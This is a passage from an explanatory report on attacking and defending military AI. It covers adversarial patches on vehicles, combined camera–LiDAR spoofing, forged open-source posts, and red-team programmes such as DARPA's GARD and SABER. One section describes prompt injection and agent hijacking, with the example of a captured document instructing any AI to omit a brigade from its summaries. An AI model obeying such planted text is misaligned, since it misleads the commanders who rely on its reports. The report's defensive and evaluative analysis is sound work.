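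Attacks on fusion systems, which combine data from several sensors, remain less studied than attacks on single sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (not the 2025 review with the same short title), examined 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars. Only seven studies attacked fusion systems, and some of those altered the data from just one sensor. They also found that papers often recommended fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack they had demonstrated.

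*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a printed patch for attacking detectors that combine ordinary and thermal images. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Some colours absorb more sunlight than others and become warmer, so a printed pattern can also appear in a thermal image. The researchers trained a small network to predict the thermal pattern from the colours, then calculated a patch to work in both types of image.

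In digital tests, the patch suppressed 57.5% to 74.6% of detections, depending on the detector and the image dataset. Patches with random shapes and colours suppressed 2.4% to 19.2%. In black-box attacks, the suppression rate was still 45% to 57% on one dataset.

The tests also support the idea that a patch made for an ordinary camera works less well against a thermal one. The full method succeeded against one detector in 73.8% of infrared cases, but in only 20.7% when the researchers left out the prediction of the thermal pattern.

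Long and colleagues then put printed patches 1.2 metres wide on car roofs and filmed them with drones. They report that the patches worked at distances of roughly 10 to 100 metres and from all sides, as long as the car's heading relative to the camera stayed within about 50 or 60 degrees. Example pictures support these ranges, but the ranges don't show how many frames the patch would spoil over a whole flight. The thermal pattern also depends on the sun, so it should fade at night.

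Changing the material as well as the colour could overcome this limit. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) combined materials that emit different amounts of heat radiation at the same temperature. The emitted power per unit area is εσT⁴, where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a constant and ε, the emissivity, depends on the material. A surface with an emissivity of 0.90 therefore emits six times as much as one with 0.15 at the same temperature. Cooling both from 20°C to 0°C reduces their emission by about a quarter but preserves the ratio. This formula leaves out heat reflected from the surroundings, which could change the contrast outdoors. The paper reports success against several detectors, but only in simulation.

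An attacker can also use coordinated signals to make a false object appear to two sensors at once. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted a false car or pedestrian into camera images and matching false points into LiDAR data. The perception system reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5%. They edited recorded data and built no attack equipment. A real attacker would have to make both signals appear at the same position within tens of milliseconds while the target vehicle was moving. The perception system also used a detector designed for LiDAR points, so the success rate alone doesn't show how much the false camera image contributed.

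### Defences against combined spoofs

Checking only whether the sensors agree won't expose a spoof that makes them agree. Zhou and colleagues propose that fusion systems also estimate each sensor's reliability, adjust its weight and keep working when one sensor becomes unusable. This should help if the spoof leaves signs in at least one sensor's data. Khan and colleagues urge researchers to treat the fusion software as a target and to test it against combined attacks.

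The defender can also add a sensor or viewpoint that the spoof doesn't cover. A false object aimed at one vehicle may not appear in the right place to another, and Hallyburton and Pajic's trust scores can use this kind of inconsistency. But if a patch on a truck fools every drone's camera in the same way, the drones' reports will agree and their trust scores may stay high.

Adding more sensors of the same type gives limited protection. Park and Yoo found that errors shared by several anchors could reduce detection from 100% to 17%, even at a shared failure rate of 10%, so they recommend using different types of position reference.

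A drone might carry an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a radar, and use a majority vote among them to decide whether a truck is present. If one patch on the truck fools both cameras, the truck stays hidden even when the radar detects it. The defender could count the two cameras as a single vote, or let a radar detection alone trigger a second look.

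## False data fed to decision-support systems

A decision-support system processes text as well as sensor data, including patrol reports, news, social media posts and transcripts of intercepted calls. An enemy can mislead it by publishing a false claim or making one over a radio channel that the other side monitors, whereas fooling a drone's camera requires putting something in front of it.

Some of the defences described above don't carry over well. Adversarial training and certified robustness assume a limit on how much an attacker can change an input. Such a limit is hard to set for text, because changing a single word can reverse what a report says, as when "empty" becomes "loaded" in a report about a missile launcher. Like an inflatable tank, a forged report doesn't have to exploit a quirk of the model. It can also stay in a database for months and turn up in answers to many questions.

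### Systems in use in 2026

The US military's Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, gathers surveillance data into a shared live view of the battlefield. Users can assign tasks there and check labels that other AI systems produce, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, lists satellites, data brokers, social media and the military's own drones and sensors among Maven's inputs. Maven also includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which the military uses to speed up target analysis and generate other intelligence.

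Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to help identify top-priority targets and choose weapons in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that it was unclear exactly how, and how much, US forces were using such tools there. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

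Homeland Security Newswire points out that more data makes decision-support systems more useful but also more exposed. The added usefulness gives armed forces a reason to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public information, which an enemy can reach more easily.

### The path of a forged post

Suppose an enemy wants its opponent to waste a missile on an empty warehouse. It posts a faked photograph of a missile launcher entering the building, with a caption that names the town. The table shows how a simplified system that combines a search engine with a language model would process the post. Real military systems may work differently.

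| Stage | What happens to the post | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The system copies the post into a database | A check of who published it and whether the picture is older than the caption claims |
| Indexing | Software stores the text in searchable form | A permanent label such as "open source, unverified" |
| Retrieval | An analyst asks about launchers near the town, and the system selects the best-matching texts | A limit on how many texts may come from public sources |
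| Summary | The language model writes a paragraph from the selected texts | A link from every sentence to the text behind it |
| Recommendation | The system proposes a strike on the warehouse | A rule that a strike needs a second, independent source |
| Approval | A commander reads the proposal | A reviewer who opens the original post |

Retrieval finds texts that are relevant, whether or not they are true. Many search systems turn the question and each text into lists of numbers, q and d, and rank the texts by

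similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. A caption that mentions the launcher and the town may score higher than a genuine patrol report that reads "warehouse empty". If the system passes on only the five best matches and the enemy has posted five versions of the caption, the language model may not receive the patrol report.

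The summary can then omit clues that would have made an analyst suspicious. For example, an analyst who opened the post might notice that the account was two days old, which the summary "A launcher entered the warehouse on Tuesday" leaves out. AI also makes it easy to produce forgeries in bulk, and Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* warns that generative AI could make open sources less valuable for intelligence.

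### False claims and planted instructions

The forged caption works because the system treats a false claim as true. An enemy can also plant text that the system follows as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. A language model receives its developers' instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where each document begins and ends, but the model may still follow an instruction inside a document.

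For example, an enemy could let its opponent capture a document containing an instruction for any AI system to leave a certain brigade out of its summary. If the model follows it, this is a hiding attack. The rest of the document may be true, so checking its facts would not reveal the problem. A filter for planted instructions, however, would not flag the caption about the launcher.

The danger grows when the software is an agent, which can take actions such as sending messages or running programs. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls prompt injection against agents "agent hijacking". An injection that makes an agent send files to the enemy is counter-AI, but it is spoofing in the sense used here only if it also leads to a false report.

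CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, analysed a public competition run by the company Gray Swan. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they found at least one successful attack against every model. That is an average of more than 19,000 attempts per model, so one success doesn't mean a model was easy to hijack. CAISI doesn't give success rates for individual models, but it reports that the rates differed sharply and that the more capable models were not always more secure.

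Even a low success rate can be enough for an enemy who can plant many documents. If each document had an independent one in 1,000 chance of working, 1,000 documents would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But similar documents would probably tend to fail together, which would lower that chance.

Some attacks in the competition worked across many models and tasks. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work against weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An enemy could therefore develop an attack on a robust public model and try it on a military system it has never seen.

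The competition doesn't give a success rate for military systems, however. An enemy usually can't see whether an attack on a classified network has worked, which makes it harder to improve the next attempt. An attacker can also do less by hijacking a system that only writes summaries than by hijacking an agent that can run programs. But a military system that contains a commercial model, as Maven does, may share that model's weaknesses.

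### The Chinese ship

Software can also produce a false report without enemy interference. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes such a case. An intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

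The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. According to that account, troops were preparing to board a ship and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war".

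The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined secret intercepted signals with public information and reached the false conclusion. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* recounts that the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that this format made the error more credible. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

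Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) calls the error a "hallucination", meaning a false answer that a model gives confidently. It does not attribute the error to an adversary, so the incident is not a known case of spoofing. The documents the chatbot used may all have been genuine. If so, checking their origin would not have exposed the mistake, but comparing the report with the manifest might have.

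Homeland Security Newswire writes that the analysts believed the components were going to Iran, but this detail may be a later addition to the story. CNN did not say where the ship was bound, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

### Checking where information comes from

A digital signature lets a recipient check who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since. It works in three steps:

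1. The sender's device calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. It uses a secret key to create a signature for that hash.
3. The recipient calculates the hash again and uses the sender's public key to check that the signature matches.

If patrol reports were digitally signed, an enemy would have to steal a key to forge one. But a signature doesn't show that the content is true. A camera pointed at an inflatable tank will produce a validly signed picture of it. Most social media posts are unsigned, so an intelligence service that rejected all unsigned material would lose much of its open-source information.

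The U.S. 7th Fleet's *C7F Legal Vigilance Report* (2026) describes boarded vessels that had used false registrations and manipulated the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity and position. A signature could show which ship's transmitter sent a message, but the crew could still have given that transmitter a false position.

Another measure is to separate trusted sources from open ones. The system could write one summary from military sensors and signed reports, and a second that also uses public material. If the launcher appears only in the second, the analyst knows that the claim depends on public sources. Secret sources need checking too, since an intercepted radio call can be as false as the one at Pokrovsk.

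Separation can also limit prompt injection. A model with no power to act could read the public documents and pass on only a place, a date and a type of object. An instruction to ignore a brigade would not fit into any of these fields, but a false location would, so this measure does little against forged claims.

A decision-support system can guard against false reports by requiring corroboration from independent sources. Suppose analysts initially see a 1% chance that a warehouse contains a launcher, and estimate that a report of a launcher is four times as likely if one is there as if none is. One report then raises the chance to about 4%. Three independent reports raise it to about 39%, because their combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Three copies of the same report leave it at about 4%, because the copies add no new evidence.

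Copied reports can be hard to recognise. CNN, Ynet, Israel National News, The Straits Times, The Indian Express and Outlook India published accounts of the Chinese ship, but all six rely on CNN's four sources. Software that counted articles would count them as six independent reports instead of one. To avoid this error, it would have to trace each claim to its origin, which is difficult when a forger hides the connection between accounts.

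### Limiting what an agent can do

If a planted instruction gets through, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can only read a database can't send its contents to an outsider, and one that can propose a drone flight but not order it leaves time to check the proposal.

The US Army wants limits of this kind on the AI agents that would defend its networks under a pilot programme called Project Griffin. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports that the Army is asking for a complete record of every action and confidence thresholds that administrators can adjust. It also wants a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds and an "undo" function for commands already given. An Army official warned that vulnerable agents would give adversaries another way to attack the network.

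The Army has presented these as requirements, not as test results. They also suit a computer network better than a battlefield, because an administrator can use an "undo" function to restore a wrongly blocked account but not to reverse a missile strike.

CAISI's post doesn't compare how often attacks succeed with and without such limits, or measure the number of forgeries that signatures, separate summaries or corroboration would stop. The case for these measures here is based on how they work, and their value in a military system would have to be measured in that system.

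### Human review as the last check

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making them less rigorous, partly because people can check the AI's labels. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship partly supports this view, since people found the mistake before anyone boarded. But the analyst who wrote the report also had the chance to check it, and the later check came only when aircraft were already in the air.

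Reviewers may not have enough time to check each recommendation. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to generate hundreds of recommendations for targets in Iran. If two reviewers split 300 recommendations and each worked for ten hours, they would have four minutes for each one. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may end up driving human decisions, even with tight safeguards.

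Requiring operators to review an AI system's output doesn't ensure that they review it carefully. The Soufan Center (2026) cites the Israeli system Lavender, which gives individuals a suspicion score. An operator technically has to review each case before a strike, but reporting from Gaza describes minimal checks despite a substantial rate of false positives. In the United States, according to Outlook India, CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny and that there was no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

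Giving reviewers the original evidence should help them check a summary, but a NATO experiment in late 2025 suggests that this may not be enough. The company Reality Defender inserted deepfakes, realistic AI-made forgeries, into a war scenario for experienced military planners. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, the planners repeatedly ignored accurate reports in favour of a single fabricated news video and ordered military action against a fictional region.

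This account comes from Reality Defender, which sells deepfake-detection software and concluded that armed forces urgently need such software. Biometric Update gives neither the number of planners nor the results of a comparison group that did not see the video. The experiment is a warning that experienced people can be fooled, but without those figures it's impossible to tell how often the video changed a decision, or whether some planners would have ordered the attack anyway.

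Human review is thus useful but insufficient on its own. A corroboration rule would strengthen it by requiring the reviewer to name a second source that doesn't depend on the post before approving the strike on the warehouse. The planners in the experiment could still have made a bad decision under this rule, but the video alone would not have been enough to justify an attack.

Review and corroboration don't catch a hiding attack, such as a planted instruction that makes the system leave a brigade out of its summary. To detect one, someone would have to read a random sample of the documents the summary didn't use. Suppose 20 of 5,000 such documents mention the brigade. A 1% sample would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them. A 10% sample would raise the chance to 88%, but someone would have to read 500 documents.

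## Testing countermeasures against an attacker who knows them

Many of the defences described above did well in their developers' tests but failed when other researchers designed attacks specifically for them. An enemy can also study a defence by capturing a drone, buying a similar one or watching which trucks the drones ignore. Testers should therefore assume that the attacker knows how a countermeasure works. Cryptographers have long likewise required a cipher to protect a message even if the enemy knows everything about the cipher except the key.

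### An adaptive evaluation, step by step

In an adaptive evaluation, the testers design attacks for the particular defence in front of them. Suppose a drone's recognition model looks for trucks, a patch detector checks each picture for tampering, and the drone sends suspicious pictures to a person. A test of this system could go as follows:

1. State what the attacker knows and can do. Here the attacker knows the model and the detector, but can only paint the truck's roof and can't choose the drone's height.
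2. Measure performance without an attack. A system that reports every object as a truck would resist every hiding attack, and this step exposes its false alarms.
3. Attack the whole system. The pattern has to get past the model, the detector and the person. If the detector flags a picture but nobody has time to look at it, the truck has still escaped.
4. Vary the attack. The testers try different patterns, different methods of calculation, patterns calculated on other models, and simple tricks such as mud or a tarpaulin.
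5. Report the worst result, together with the conditions from step 1.

The testers should also check that their attack works at all. If they may change the whole picture as much as they like, a working attack should stop the system from finding trucks. If the system still finds them, the attack has a fault, and good scores under tighter limits are weak evidence that the system can resist attack.

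The worst-case result depends on what the attacker can choose. Suppose a system detects 60 of 100 trucks when they are all painted with one pattern and 65 when they are all painted with another, but only 40 of the trucks are detected whichever pattern they have. An enemy who must use the same pattern on every truck can reduce detections to 60, while one who can choose the better pattern for each truck can reduce them to 40. The average for the two patterns, 62.5, overstates how well the system would do against either enemy.

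### When secrecy justifies a weaker assumption

Military developers may object that the enemy doesn't have their model. DARPA's programme announcement, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), distinguishes attackers who know the whole model, attackers who can only send it inputs and observe its outputs, and "blind" attackers who can do neither. The term "black-box", as used so far, covers the last two groups.

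Some attacks require seeing how a system responds to thousands of inputs, which is impractical on a battlefield. A truck's crew can see whether a drone dives or flies past, but each flight gives only one response, and the drone may have flown past for reasons other than failing to recognize the truck. An enemy who captures a working drone, however, can test it on as many pictures as they like.

A weaker assumption is therefore reasonable for a secret that the defender can protect and quickly replace, such as a cryptographic key. It may also be reasonable for a model in a guarded data centre if the enemy can't see its answers and the developers didn't build it from a public model. It is hard to justify for a model that flies over enemy territory on hundreds of drones, because the enemy can recover the model from a single crashed drone.

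Developers can test against attackers with several levels of knowledge instead of relying on one assumption about what the attacker knows. If a system finds 85% of trucks when the attacker knows nothing about the model and 30% when the attacker knows everything about it, a leak of the model could lower the detection rate by 55 percentage points. That figure helps a commander decide how much to spend on protecting the model and how quickly a replacement must be ready.

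### GARD's aims and measures

DARPA planned GARD as a four-year programme with three aims: a theory of what makes a model defensible, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way to evaluate those defences. It excluded defences against a single attack and methods that only detect attacks. Every team developing defences had to protect still images and either sound or video. The plan began with single sensors, moved on to several sensors of the same kind and ended with mixed types, such as a camera with LiDAR.

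An organisation that won a contract to develop defences could not also build the platform used to test them. Each phase was to include at least one scenario in the physical world. The attacks were to become harder, with white-box attacks planned for the last phase.

GARD's two main scores compare four accuracy figures:

- N is the accuracy without an attack.
- P is the accuracy under attack without a defence.
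- B is the accuracy under attack with a standard defence, such as adversarial training.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The first score is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores, and the second compares this gain with that of the standard defence:

recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement = (M − P) / (B − P)

In an invented case, an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 20%. The standard defence raises it to 40% and the new one to 60%. The recovery is 40/70, or 0.57, and the improvement is 40/20, or 2. DARPA set these minimum goals:

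| | Phase 1 (recovery / improvement) | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

The improvement score depends heavily on the standard defence. If that defence already restores 20% of the lost accuracy, even a perfect new defence is only five times as good. An improvement of 100 is possible only if the standard defence restores 1% or less. A team could therefore miss the final goal for sound just because the standard defence worked fairly well.

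Both scores also depend on the attack. DARPA warned that a weak attack could make the accuracy that a defence failed to recover, N − M, look small. GARD used only published attacks and did not allow its teams to develop new ones for their research, though the builders of the test platform could adapt published attacks to a scenario. An attack aimed at the particular weakness of a new defence can't have been published before the defence existed, so GARD's tests were adaptive only to the extent that the evaluators adapted published attacks.

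GARD also excluded military systems and datasets, because DARPA regarded it as basic research. Even excellent scores would therefore have been little direct evidence of how well a countermeasure would work on a drone over a battlefield.

### Armory and the other public tools

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) publicly released the programme's tools, developed by researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google. The main one was Armory, a virtual platform on which researchers can test a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test. Two laboratories can therefore run the same test on different defences.

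Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code. ART covers spoofing, data poisoning and attempts to extract a model or information about its training data. The release also included APRICOT, a dataset for research on physical patches and object detectors.

Like AutoAttack, a library of known attacks can't replace an attack designed for the specific defence. To teach researchers how to design such attacks, Google contributed "test dummies", defences that follow common ideas and have known faults, so researchers can practise finding out why they fail.

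Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, defended the public release by pointing to cryptography, which had improved because its researchers let others try to break their work. In May 2022, the Pentagon's operational test office posted DARPA's description of GARD and its tools on its website.

DARPA later gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which was founded in 2022 to speed up the department's use of AI. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek of DARPA said the office could customise them for military needs. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

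Turek also said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. Neither DefenseScoop nor DARPA's programme page gives figures for them. GARD's teams had to publish, so the academic literature may contain results for individual defences. But without scores against the programme's goals, an outsider can't tell whether "state-of-the-art" meant restoring 95% of the lost accuracy or 30%.

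### SABER's combined attacks

SABER, which DARPA announced in March 2025, focuses on military vehicles rather than civilian data. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said that the unexplored danger was an enemy who combines several kinds of attack. SABER's red team can use physical changes, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. For example, it could break into a computer, copy a model's weights and use them to design a printed patch.

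Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the retraining process. SABER therefore covers poisoning and intrusion as well as spoofing. Its exercises include a working retraining pipeline, but the vehicle's developers may not train on the data the red team has corrupted.

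The red team gets no passwords, back doors or model weights before an exercise and has to gain access as an enemy would, according to DARPA's announcement. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will receive general information about each system, which the organisers will vary to measure how much it helps the team. They plan to test white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last of which presumably resembles GARD's blind attack. If DARPA published the results, they would show how much secrecy protects a real military system, which RAND could only estimate from a small classifier.

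| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, LiDAR, radar | Ordinary camera, perhaps a thermal one |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Reduce the share of reconnaissance and strike missions completed |
| Planned months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

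Each exercise consists of four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline. In the others, it also uses tools the contractors have developed for SABER.

Testing against these aims measures what a commander cares about more directly than a detection score does. A patch that fools a vehicle's camera in every frame achieves little if LiDAR keeps the vehicle on course. But average speed can also mislead, because a vehicle may sensibly slow down when its images look suspicious, or maintain its speed because it has not detected a ditch. The results would be easier to interpret if the testers also recorded crashes and wrong turns.

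### Performance, time and cost

DARPA combines three quantities into one measure of the red team's effectiveness, R:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ reflect each quantity's importance in the exercise and, according to DARPA's presentation to bidders, add up to 1. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack raises R. The goals are increases of 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline in the second, third and fourth experiments.

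Suppose the three weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 16 km/h, so that P = 0.8. If T and C are both 0.5, R is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The red team could raise R by 40% by slowing the vehicle to about 6 km/h at the same time and cost, or by leaving it at 16 km/h and cutting time and cost each by just over half. A 40% increase alone therefore doesn't show that the attacks have become more damaging, and a reader would also need the values of P, T and C.

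The same presentation calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk. By the formula, 1/R falls as attacks become more effective, so a low value would mean a high risk.

Any increase would also be hard to attribute to the new tools. DARPA hypothesizes that a red team with these tools can assess a system better than a team without them. But the same government team is to run all four experiments, and over nine months it will get to know the vehicle, so its last attacks might work better than its first even with the old tools. DARPA could separate the two effects by giving a second team equal time with the vehicle but only the old tools.

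SABER doesn't aim to test countermeasures. DARPA was asked whether the programme was interested in defence as well as attack, and answered that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities and "not interested in defense". The red team will give the vehicles' developers feedback, but improving their systems is outside the programme. SABER may therefore show that a patch slows a vehicle without measuring how much a patch detector would have helped.

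### Contracts and a late start

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025. According to DARPA's award notice, the first announced contract, worth $3.9 million, went to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists 51 bids and an end date of 31 January 2028.

Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million later in February (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, and DARPA may award more.

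BAE's contract lasts 24 months, the length DARPA planned for the programme. If the schedule runs from the start of that contract, the ground-vehicle experiments would fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise would begin in March 2027. DARPA has not confirmed these dates, which are about three months later than the original plan implied. They could change again depending on when the other contracts start.

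DARPA's programme page gives no results. By October 2026, the red team may have completed two of the ground-vehicle experiments, but outsiders could make little use of the baseline without knowing the test conditions.

### Trials by other governments

The United States, Britain and Australia tested robotic ground vehicles together in late 2023, before SABER began. The exercise, called TORVICE, took place at a training area in South Australia (Cooper, 2024, *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*). Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on the vehicles, which stood in for mobile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles used in long-range strikes.

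Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said the partners had carried out "rigorous red teaming" to find and reduce weaknesses. Cooper doesn't report which attacks worked, how often, or whether any countermeasure helped. TORVICE shows that governments have run such tests in the field, but it has produced no public figures.

The NATO deepfake experiment provides no usable figures either. CAISI was able to publish figures on its competition to hijack AI agents partly because the competition was public and didn't involve military systems.

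These gaps exist partly because the field is new. In 2025 DARPA told bidders that the Pentagon had no suitable guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no test range for combining digital, cyber and physical attacks. The Pentagon's established procedures for testing cybersecurity had no equivalent for AI.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness under the test conditions. If the red team fails, the system may still be vulnerable, because the team may have chosen the wrong attack or run out of time.

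Repeating the test reduces only part of this uncertainty, because it gives no evidence about attacks the red team never tried. Even for an attack it did try, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% after about 20 failures in a row, as with the die-cast vehicles. It takes about 300 to bring that limit down to 1%. A week-long experiment with a real vehicle is unlikely to include so many runs, and runs on the same track in the same weather are not fully independent.

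A red team that makes too few attempts can miss a rare failure. The hijacking competition averaged more than 19,000 attempts per model. If a model's true failure rate were one in 19,000, a red team that stopped after 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of finding no failures.

A mathematical guarantee would avoid this problem, but the available ones cover only small changes or patches of limited size. For most spoofs, red teams remain the better source of evidence, and their results are more useful when reported with the effort behind them. A commander learns more from a report that five specialists with white-box access spent a month and slowed the vehicle by 10% than from one that says only that the team found no way to stop it. An enemy with less access would probably need longer, though it might also think of a better attack.

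Red teams are especially useful for comparisons. If the same team attacks a drone with and without a patch detector, under the same conditions and with time to adapt to the detector, the difference in its success rate is an estimate of how much the detector helps against that team. The estimate can be too high if a more skilled enemy would find a way around the detector. But it still helps a buyer choose between two countermeasures when no one can prove either of them secure.

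### How classification limits the public evidence

SABER's exercises require participants to hold at least a Secret clearance, and its researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. These rules protect the vehicles in the test, because a detailed account of an adversarial patch that works against a drone would help an enemy until every drone had a fix.

Outside researchers can't check a classified defence for mistakes. They were able to expose the faults in published defences because the developers had described their methods and claims. A classified defence may contain the same kind of fault, but far fewer people can look for it. Some official checks remain, since SIGNAL Media names the Pentagon's test office, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency among SABER's partners, and the red team is separate from the developers of the vehicles. But these bodies belong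 to the same government that wants to use the systems.

Classification also limits which attacks the red team can use. DARPA excludes techniques classified above Secret, so the team may be unable to use the best methods known to American specialists. An enemy faces no such restriction, so a vehicle that withstands every attack in SABER could still be vulnerable to one of the excluded techniques.

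Anyone can rerun GARD's tools, but GARD excluded military systems, whereas SABER tests military systems but only people with a clearance can examine the results. A public claim that a military countermeasure works therefore relies either on civilian tests, which may not apply to military systems, or on military tests that outsiders can't check.

DARPA could narrow the gap without publishing an attack. Once the developers had repaired the weakness, it could release the number of runs, what access the red team had, how long the team spent, and how the system performed with and without an attack. It would have to release unfavourable results too, because the countermeasures would look stronger than they are if agencies released only the tests that their systems passed.

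## How attack and defence answer each other in the field

Unlike a red team, which stops when its experiment ends, an enemy can keep changing its methods for as long as the war lasts. The defender can too, so each side has to prepare for the other's next move.

### One truck, seven moves

If recognition software on patrolling drones can find a supply truck on a road, the truck's crew might put a patch on its roof, computed to fool the software. If the drones' owner then installs a patch detector, the crew could switch to a pattern that resembles an ordinary cargo marking, which is harder to notice but fools the recognition model less often.

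The owner adds a thermal camera, because a marking on the roof doesn't cool the engine. The crew may then give up on hiding and instead set out four inflatable trucks, each with a heater, a radar reflector and a radio, and park the real one among them. Every sensor now detects five trucks. To find the real one, the owner has to watch over time for a truck that drives off, leaves tracks and returns, because the inflatable ones stay in the same clearing for days.

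When an attacker switches from hiding to using decoys, an earlier defence can become a weakness. A system that reports a target whenever any one of its sensors detects something is hard to hide from but easy to fool with a decoy.

The table shows how far each move has progressed, according to public evidence. "Tested" means tried with real objects and sensors, and "simulated" means tried with altered pictures, recorded data or a computer model.

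| Move | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition software | Fielded | Drones over Russian-held Ukraine |
| Pattern on the truck | Stripes fielded, patches tested | No measurements for stripes; trials on a few cars for patches |
| Patch detector | Simulated | Patches added to stored pictures |
| Natural-looking pattern | Simulated | Decals in a computer-generated city |
| Second sensor | Thermal cameras fielded, automatic comparison simulated | Mostly recorded road scenes and edited pictures |
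| Decoy with several signatures | Simple decoys fielded, richer ones on sale | Radar-reflecting drones over Ukraine; Chinese sales catalogues |
| Behavioural check | Proposed | No public trial on trucks |

No public source describes a contest that went through all seven moves. The closest example of an automatic behavioural check may be in a 2024 Chinese study, reported by Defense One, which set out a framework for underwater vehicles to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship.

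### Window over Hamburg

A well-documented earlier contest was over Window, the British codename for metal strips that aircraft dropped to deceive German radar. Before Window, Germany had refined its line of radar defences and put radar in its night fighters, and Britain had introduced radio countermeasures and better navigation, according to an article in the RAF's Air Power Review. British losses were still barely sustainable.

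National Geographic's *The bombing of Hamburg foreshadowed the horrors of Hiroshima* credits the invention to the British scientist Joan Curran. A metal strip reflects radio waves most strongly when its length is about half the wavelength. The German Würzburg radar used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so strips about 27 centimetres long gave the strongest echo. A cloud of them looked like a large object on the radar screen.

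By early 1943, tests had convinced Bomber Command that Window would work, according to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*. But the encyclopedia article *Chaff (countermeasure)* says Britain hesitated to use it because Professor Lindemann, the government's leading scientific adviser, expected the German air force to copy the strips and launch a new Blitz. Germany had also thought of the idea and held back for the same reason, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. Britain used Window against Hamburg in July 1943, when its planners believed their newer radars could cope with a German copy. National Geographic writes that the strips made German radar "all but useless".

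The Germans had been working on a countermeasure for months. *Düppel considerations*, a list of documents named after the German word for Window, records a call for immediate action from the air ministry on 29 October 1942. On 6 January 1943, a test station recommended investigating Würzlaus, a method based on the Doppler effect. A moving object changes the frequency of a radar echo by

f = 2v/λ,

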